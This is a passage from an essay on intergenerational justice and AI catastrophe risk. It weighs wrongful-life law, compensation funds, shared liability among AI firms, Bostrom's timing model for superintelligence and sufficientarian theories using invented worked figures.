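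Courts in continental Europe have sometimes been more generous. In 2000 France's highest civil court allowed Nicolas Perruche, who was born severely disabled after a medical error about his mother's rubella, to claim compensation for his disability. The decision caused an outcry, and in 2002 the French Parliament passed a law under which nobody can claim damages merely for being born. The law left the costs of living with the disability to be covered by public support. In 2005 the Dutch Supreme Court decided the case of Kelly, a girl with severe disabilities whose midwife had failed to have a hereditary risk investigated. It went further than California had, upholding her right to damages for her own suffering as well as for the cost of her care.

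Where courts have awarded the child anything, it has usually been money for needs. The extra expenses that Joy Turpin could claim are close to a payment for a shortfall, since they cover what she needs to live with her condition and don't depend on comparing her life with never having existed. This gives the shortfall measure only limited support, because all these cases involved a named child, a particular medical error and parents who would have chosen differently, and a claim by someone living in the ruins of 2150 would involve none of these.

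### What a shortfall fund would cost

With invented numbers, suppose that a catastrophe would leave ten million people born in 2150 short of the threshold by $3,000 a year each, for 80 years. Making up their shortfalls would take

10,000,000 × $3,000 × 80 = $2.4 trillion.

If the catastrophe has a probability of 1 percent, the expected cost is $24 billion. If that amount is set aside in advance and the catastrophe happens, the fund can pay only 1 percent of the bill, which gives each person $30 a year instead of $3,000. The expected cost is the right amount for an insurer to set aside per risk if it covers a hundred such independent risks and expects to pay out on one, but it isn't enough for a society that runs the risk once.

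Interest makes full funding cheaper. If someone invests about $111 billion in 2030 at 2 percent a year above inflation, and the money keeps growing while the ten million are alive, it is enough to pay all of them in full. The cost is lower because the investments grow, not because the people of 2150 matter less. This assumes that the growth continues for two centuries and that the catastrophe does not destroy the investments, which is in doubt.

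Ten million is also a very small number of victims. If the ruined world contained three billion people, each with the same shortfall, the undiscounted cost would be $720 trillion, or about six times the world's annual economic output. The figures also hold only if $3,000 buys what people need. Where there are no doctors, clean water or working factories, no amount of money can raise people above the threshold.

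### The windfall and the shortfall

The money for compensation and the need for it mostly arise in different futures, which is the deeper difficulty. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that AI produces a windfall of $10 trillion a year if there is no catastrophe.

| The future | Windfall | People below the threshold | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe, wealth shared | $10 trillion a year | None | Owners of the AI systems |
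| No catastrophe, wealth concentrated | $10 trillion a year | Ten million | Owners of the AI systems |
| Ruin | None | Nearly everyone | Perhaps nobody |
| Extinction | None | Nobody alive | Nobody |

If the wealth is shared, the owners could easily afford to make up any shortfall, but there is none. If the world is in ruins, almost everyone has a shortfall and the company that caused it has probably ceased to exist. Disgorgement has the same problem, because the wrong is profitable only if things go well.

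Bostrom and colleagues accept that people now alive should be paid in the good futures for having been at risk. This makes sense for the girl in Azerbaijan, because she is the same person in every future. She is paid if things go well, and if they go badly, she has at least had the chance of a large payment. Chloe, who most needs compensation, exists only in the ruined future, so a payment in the good one goes to other people. On the probability reading, those people have a complaint of their own, since someone exposed them to too much risk. But they may be six times as well off as the average person today, so the payment would hardly matter to them.

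Concentrated wealth is the exception, because the windfall and the shortfalls exist at the same time. If ten million people are each $3,000 a year short, they need $30 billion a year, or 0.3 percent of the hypothetical windfall, which the owners could afford. The claimants' complaint is mainly about how the owners share the wealth, though they could also argue, based on risk, that the owners became rich by endangering people like them.

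Two other situations are also more favourable. If an AI system remains dangerous but has not yet caused a disaster, its owners still have the money to make it safe. If a catastrophe is limited, people outside the affected area can pay. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) cites an estimate of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which struck New Orleans in 2005. The American economy as a whole could still help the victims.

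### Funding, insurance and shared liability

Anyone who wants to compensate people living after a disaster has to set resources aside before it happens. Shares in AI companies would be a poor choice, since they are worth most in futures where nobody needs compensation. Government bonds may be no better if the governments that issued them fall. A useful fund would probably hold physical supplies in several countries, which might include tools, printed medical and farming manuals, and equipment for making basic drugs. These supplies could help survivors meet their basic needs, though they would not restore a lost political system or return control from AI systems to people.

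A company with liability insurance pays premiums, and the insurer pays the victims if the company harms someone. The insurer can do this because most of its customers have no accident in the same year. A global catastrophe would hit the insurer's customers, investments and offices at once. Liability insurance could work for smaller AI disasters, but no insurer could pay for the worst ones.

Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes a scheme for disasters too large for one company to pay for. He calls AI developers "judgment-proof" because they could not pay the full damages for a sufficiently large catastrophe. Since they can lose no more than they own, they have too little reason to prevent anything worse, and victims go uncompensated for the rest. He cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, which is more than any AI company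 could pay.

Under his proposal, the other leading AI companies would have to cover any damages that the responsible company could not pay. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from such things as computing power and AI revenue, much as the agency that insures American bank deposits charges riskier banks more. He models the scheme on the American state associations that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. Because each company might have to pay for its rivals' mistakes, it would have a reason to watch them, share safety tools and agree on common precautions.

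Moral hazard is an obvious worry, because a company may take more risks if its rivals share the cost. Friedman suggests making the others pay only once the responsible company has run out of money. He also argues that companies already have this incentive, since the public now bears whatever they cannot pay. That seems right, and it is better for the cost to fall on competitors, who can do something about the risk, than on victims who can't. But to do so, competitors would have to know what was happening inside one another's laboratories, and they have strong commercial reasons to keep that secret.

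How much shared liability would help future people depends on the size of the disaster. Suppose there are ten companies, each worth $300 billion, and one causes the $2.4 trillion catastrophe in the example above. Alone, it can pay an eighth of the damages. Together, the ten are worth $3 trillion and can pay all of it, if their value holds. If the catastrophe wipes out 80 percent of their value, they have $600 billion and can pay a quarter. If it destroys the economy, they can pay nothing. Very few companies last 120 years, so the people of 2150 could not count on any of these ten. Shared liability may help them more by making a catastrophe less likely than by compensating them for one.

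Friedman also notes that the scheme applies only once a court has found a company liable. A court that followed *Harriton v Stephens* might well find that a company was not liable to anyone who owed her existence to its decisions, leaving no damages for the other companies to share. A legislature could avoid this problem by requiring the companies to pay into a fund for everyone whom an AI catastrophe leaves below a set minimum. As with the French law on disability, a claimant would have to show what she needs, but not that she would have been born anyway.

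## Who would owe it, and the claims of people living now

A person like Chloe could have a claim to compensation against whoever imposed the risk or profited from it, or a claim of distributive justice against everyone able to help. If a fund pays anyone below a minimum, whatever the cause, it is not obvious why AI companies should finance it while a rich country with no AI industry pays nothing.

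### Natural and man-made climate change

Gosseries separates duties of justice from duties not to harm, and favours the distributive answer, which the non-identity problem does not undermine. He also rejects the idea, common in climate debates, that the descendants of past polluters owe special compensation. Because they have done nothing wrong themselves, they owe only what everybody owes, apart from some symbolic duties.

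Unruh describes two imagined worlds behind this view. In one, the climate is getting worse from entirely natural causes, and people can stop it without sacrificing anything. In the other, people have caused most of the change and can stop it only by making significant sacrifices. Gosseries holds that the duty to act is at least as strong in the first world as in the second, which suggests that a duty to prevent harm does not depend on having caused the danger.

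Unruh points out that the two worlds differ in cost as well as in cause. The duty in the first may be strong only because acting is free. She adds a third world, where the causes are natural and stopping the change is costly, and finds it less clear that this world is morally the same as the second. One reason they might differ is that institutions outlast the people who run them, so citizens might share responsibility for what their state did before they were born. She is not confident that this argument succeeds.

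The same comparison works for AI. Suppose that in 2150 an AI catastrophe has ruined one region and a volcanic eruption has ruined another, and that the state which licensed the AI system still exists but can help only one of them. If both regions are equally badly off, it seems right for the state to help the first. If the second is much worse off, this is far less clear. Rendall (2011), in *Climate Change and the Threat of Disaster*, thinks that if the same money could either spare ten people from the effects of climate change or save a thousand from malaria, we would not have to choose the ten because our own emissions had endangered them. Causing a shortfall seems to strengthen the victims' claim against you without putting it ahead of every other claim.

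### Developers, investors, states and users

*The burden-sharing implications of the fixed-identity argument in climate ethics* (Corvino, 2025) distinguishes three principles for sharing the costs of climate change: polluters pay, beneficiaries pay, or those able to pay do so. These principles can assign the costs to different parties. A country that lives on financial services, for example, may have grown rich from other countries' emissions while emitting little itself. The same principles can be applied to AI.

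| Who pays | Those with the largest share | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Those who imposed the risk | Developers, and states that licensed their systems | The people who decided may be long dead |
| Those who benefited | Investors, and to a small extent users | Later beneficiaries may owe their existence to AI too |
| Those able to pay | Rich states and rich individuals | A careful country pays as much as a reckless one |

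The difficulty with making beneficiaries pay is similar to Chloe's. Corvino notes that the people who now enjoy the benefits of past emissions would not exist without them, so on a comparative account they have not benefited. Someone who inherits AI shares in 2100 could make the same argument. Disgorgement avoids this problem only as long as the company or the original investors still have the money.

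Corvino's main argument concerns philosophers who accept that a choice cannot harm people who owe their existence to it. They can still object to high emissions, because some of the people who will suffer from climate change are already alive. Lukas Tank developed this "fixed-identity argument" in 2022. Corvino accepts it as a reason to cut emissions but thinks it changes who should pay. About a third of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry dates from before 1980, and more than 70 percent of the people now living were conceived later. On these philosophers' comparative view of harm, those early emissions have not harmed most living people, who therefore have no claim to compensation for them. The cost has to fall on whoever is richest now. These philosophers also can't use threshold harm only to divide the costs, because if it works there, they have no reason to reject it elsewhere.

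Suppose two countries need to raise $100 billion for people whom an AI catastrophe has left below the threshold. The first imposed 80 percent of the risk and has 30 percent of the wealth, while the second imposed 20 percent and has 70 percent. On the threshold account, the first country owes $80 billion. If instead only comparative harm calls for compensation, and 40 percent of the cost is for people who would have existed anyway, the first country owes 80 percent of that $40 billion as compensation and 30 percent of the other $60 billion according to its wealth. Its total is then $50 billion, which is $30 billion less because of the non-identity problem.

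One might try to recover that money by arguing that the first country wronged later people when it failed to pay its earlier victims. Corvino doubts that this works for old emissions, because people who did not know they were changing the climate could not have known they owed anyone compensation. AI developers could hardly claim such ignorance, since some of them publish reports on the catastrophic risks of their own systems.

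### What delay costs people now alive

An AI catastrophe could kill Ana, who will exist regardless, so there is a reason to prevent it even if nobody can wrong Chloe. But slowing down AI may protect later generations at the expense of people who are already old or ill, whereas cutting emissions protects young people and later generations alike. An argument that relied only on people living now could therefore end up favouring faster AI development.

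Bostrom makes the case for haste. He likens superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since about 170,000 people already die every day. His timing model assumes that people now face a constant yearly risk of death of 1 in 40, which falls to 1 in 1,400 after a successful launch. Safety research steadily reduces the chance that a launch kills everyone. If that chance is *p* today and shrinks at a continuous rate *r*, the wait that maximises the life expectancy of people now alive is

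*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best policy is to launch at once. When research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the formula recommends no wait for an initial risk of 5 percent, about eight months for 20 percent and a little over nine years for 50 percent.

In the invented example, a government could cut the total risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 1 percent by waiting ten years. Under Bostrom's assumptions, if every catastrophe killed everyone, people alive today would live an average of 1,330 more years after an immediate launch and about 1,090 more if the government waited.

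The model's constant death rate exaggerates how strongly the interests of people living now favour haste. At 1 in 40 a year, 22 percent of them would die within ten years. But the actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day adds up to about 620 million in a decade, which is under 8 percent of the world's population. With that figure, people would lose an average of about 40 years of life by waiting, instead of 240. If the risk instead fell from 10 percent to 2 percent, launching at once would still be better under the formula, but waiting would be slightly better with the realistic number of deaths.

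It is also unclear how much these extra years matter to justice, since nearly all of them come after a lifespan that most people today would consider full. Bostrom describes a "full cup" stance, on which it is unfortunate to die before about seventy but not much better to live far beyond it. He says this stance would make the best timeline significantly longer, because the young would have more to lose from a failed launch than the old would have to gain from a successful one. He rejects it, partly because old people themselves value their lives highly. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that long lives are worth having, but a sufficientarian can agree and still think that a person who dies at 85, before the cure exists, has a weaker claim than a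 person born into ruins.

Bostrom's argument about the worse off is a better reason for speed. People who are sick, old or poor have less to lose from the launch of a superintelligence and less time to wait, so giving them priority makes the best launch date earlier. The argument is strongest for people who are below the threshold because of diseases that nobody can yet cure, and weaker for people who lack clean water or ordinary medicines, which others could provide now without a superintelligence.

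Not everyone alive today wants superintelligence built quickly. Haggstrom, who is 58, fears that the race to build it will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom does not think his models settle what policy should be. He leans towards developing the capability quickly and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers can test the actual system and safety work should progress fastest. Such a pause would also help people born later, because they benefit from any reduction in risk that the living achieve before deployment.

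### Weighing certain poverty against possible ruin

Some people alive today are below any plausible threshold, while Chloe will fall below one only if things go badly. In *Intergenerational Justice and Freedom from Deprivation*, Timmer (2024) seeks a middle way between strong sufficientarianism, which he thinks sacrifices too much above the threshold, and weak sufficientarianism, which lets enough benefits to affluent people outweigh deprivation.

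Timmer's alternative, semi-strong sufficientarianism, has two thresholds. People below the lower one are deprived, and people above the higher one are affluent, though their lives could still improve. Relieving deprivation in one generation always comes before providing affluence in another, but not always before benefiting people between the two thresholds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that deprivation ends at 100 and affluence begins at 400. A government can raise a million living people from 70 to 80, or spend the money on a billion people born after 2100, who would already be above 100 and would each gain 30 points. Where the theory allows weighing, a point below 100 counts a hundred times as much as a point above it. The benefit to the living then has a weight of 1 billion, compared with 30 billion for the benefit to the future people.

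| Future people would move | Strong | Weak | Semi-strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 120 to 150 | Help the living | Help future people | Help future people |
| From 600 to 630 | Help the living | Help future people | Help the living |

On Timmer's view, making a wealthy future still wealthier would never justify leaving people in poverty today. His view has odd results near the upper threshold. If that threshold is 400, a deprived person has absolute priority over someone at 401 but not over someone at 399. He accepts this to avoid worse problems. The view also needs something like a risk limit, because if preventing even a tiny chance of deprivation took priority over any amount of affluence, the paralysis objection would return.

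Timmer's rule also leaves open how to choose between deprivation now and deprivation later. Rendall proposes minimising expected deprivation, which depends on the share of all present and future people at risk, the probability that they fall below the threshold and how far they would fall. In another invented example, 700 million living people are 30 points short, for a total shortfall of 21 billion points. There is also a 1 percent chance that AI leaves each later generation of eight billion people 65 points short, an expected shortfall of 5.2 billion points per generation. Ending today's poverty would reduce expected deprivation more than removing the AI risk would if the later deprivation lasted four generations, but less if it lasted five.

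This is why Rendall thinks a significant chance of permanent impoverishment outweighs even a high probability that parts of the world stay poor for several generations. The conclusion depends heavily on how long the impoverishment would last and how likely it is, and both are hard to estimate for AI. Rendall also admits that his rule would give enormous weight to tiny chances of permanent disaster. He thinks the choice is mostly unnecessary for climate change, since rich countries could afford to cut emissions and relieve poverty at the same time. They could also afford both AI safety research and clean water. Only a long delay to AI itself would harm people living now in ways that money might not make up for.

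### Whether the living count for more

Rendall gives equal weight to equal deprivation, whenever it occurs. Floris (2026) argues in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future* that the living have a stronger claim. He thinks future people have rights now, as "expected persons" who will probably exist, and that we can wrong them now whatever happens later. That fits the probability reading of threshold rights. But he argues that being an expected person matters only because being a person matters, so actual persons have a higher moral status at present. Once future people exist, they will have the same status that we have now.

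The difference does not justify neglecting future people. In one of Floris's cases, present people can use resources either to limit severe climate change for people living two thousand years from now or to gain trivial benefits for themselves. He thinks they ought to help the future people, because far more is at stake for them. In a revised case, present people could instead use the resources to feed living people who have gone without proper nutrition for a long time. If the interests are equally weighty, he says, the living people should come first.

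The step from "matters because of" to "matters less" is questionable. A criminal who plants a bomb in a kindergarten wrongs children who will be born before it explodes, and it is hard to believe that he wrongs them less than he would wrong children already in the room. We also risk counting uncertainty twice. If we have already reduced the weight of Chloe's interests because she may never live in a ruined world, we need a further reason to reduce it again because she is only an expected person. A simpler reason to help the living first is that we can be sure of reaching them, whereas a fund for 2150 may be lost or stolen.

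People who suffer now may also resent a debate that is mostly about extinction. McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, observes that many indigenous groups have already suffered the mass death, displacement and cultural destruction that others fear for humanity as a whole. McLaughlin argues that climate justice has paid little attention to extinction because any acceptable limit on warming demands much more than avoiding extinction. Simon Caney's more modest version of such a limit, for example, is that climate change must not prevent anybody, now or later, from having the basic goods needed for a sufficiently good life. A similar limit on AI would rule out Chloe's ruined world, and also a successful transition that left people without food or health care.

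McLaughlin also considers Samuel Scheffler's argument that much of what we do would seem pointless if we knew that humanity would die out soon after us. If Scheffler is right, people living now have a stake in the survival of later generations that a calculation of life expectancy leaves out. McLaughlin finds the evidence from climate change mixed, since many young people who think humanity is doomed are frightened and angry but not generally apathetic.

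### Letting richer descendants pay

Rendall suggests a way to reduce the burden on people now alive. He imagines someone with a good job who expects to leave his heirs a fortune, but would leave them penniless if he died at work and the stock market crashed. The man ought to buy life insurance, and if the premiums are hard to afford, he may fairly save less to pay them. His heirs will inherit a smaller fortune, but they will still be richer than he is and no longer at risk of destitution.

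A society can do something similar by financing precautions with public debt or by investing less in other things. Debt lets today's taxpayers pay less and tomorrow's pay more, although, as Rendall notes, a whole generation cannot borrow from the future, because every loan comes out of present resources. Suppose a government borrows $100 billion for AI safety in 2030 and repays it in 2060 with interest of 2 percent a year above inflation. The repayment is about $181 billion. If incomes have doubled by then, that is a smaller share of income than $100 billion was in 2030.

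The comparison with insurance is imperfect because the heirs in Rendall's example are the same people whether or not disaster strikes, whereas Chloe is never born if the precautions work. The people who repay the debt were therefore never in danger of living her life, but they still have reason to pay if they have plenty and the money prevented others from having far too little. The repayments should then come from those who own the AI windfall, since a tax on everybody would also fall on people who hadn't benefited from it. By the same reasoning, a rich future could help pay for relieving poverty today, and Rendall wants some of the borrowed money to go to poor countries.

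### What companies might promise

In *The Windfall Clause*, the best-known proposal for a promise from AI companies, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) suggest that companies voluntarily sign a binding agreement to donate part of their profits if those profits become extraordinarily large. Their example threshold is an annual profit of at least 1 percent of the world's economic output, which would now be about $1.2 trillion. They argue that American company law allows directors to sign because the promise has a low expected cost and could bring goodwill from employees, customers and governments.

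The proposal mixes compensation with distribution. O'Keefe and colleagues want the money to compensate people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own, reduce inequality and ease the transition for the most vulnerable. These aims address the economic effects of AI that works, so someone who kept her job would have no special claim to the money, even if a company had exposed her to a risk of catastrophe. The trigger for payment is how much a company earns, not how many people lack enough. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the distribution rules largely open, so a distributor could adopt a sufficiency threshold, though the trigger does not require one.

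Bostrom's plan for worldwide share ownership and Friedman's plan for shared liability also set no minimum, so neither would entitle a person to anything simply because she was below a threshold.

A windfall clause could come closer to threshold rights if it set a minimum and gave people below it the first claim on the money, including people not yet born when the company signed. This would help in a future where a few owners have become rich and millions of people are still poor. It would do nothing for Chloe, because the company that ruined her world would never have made enough profit to trigger the clause.
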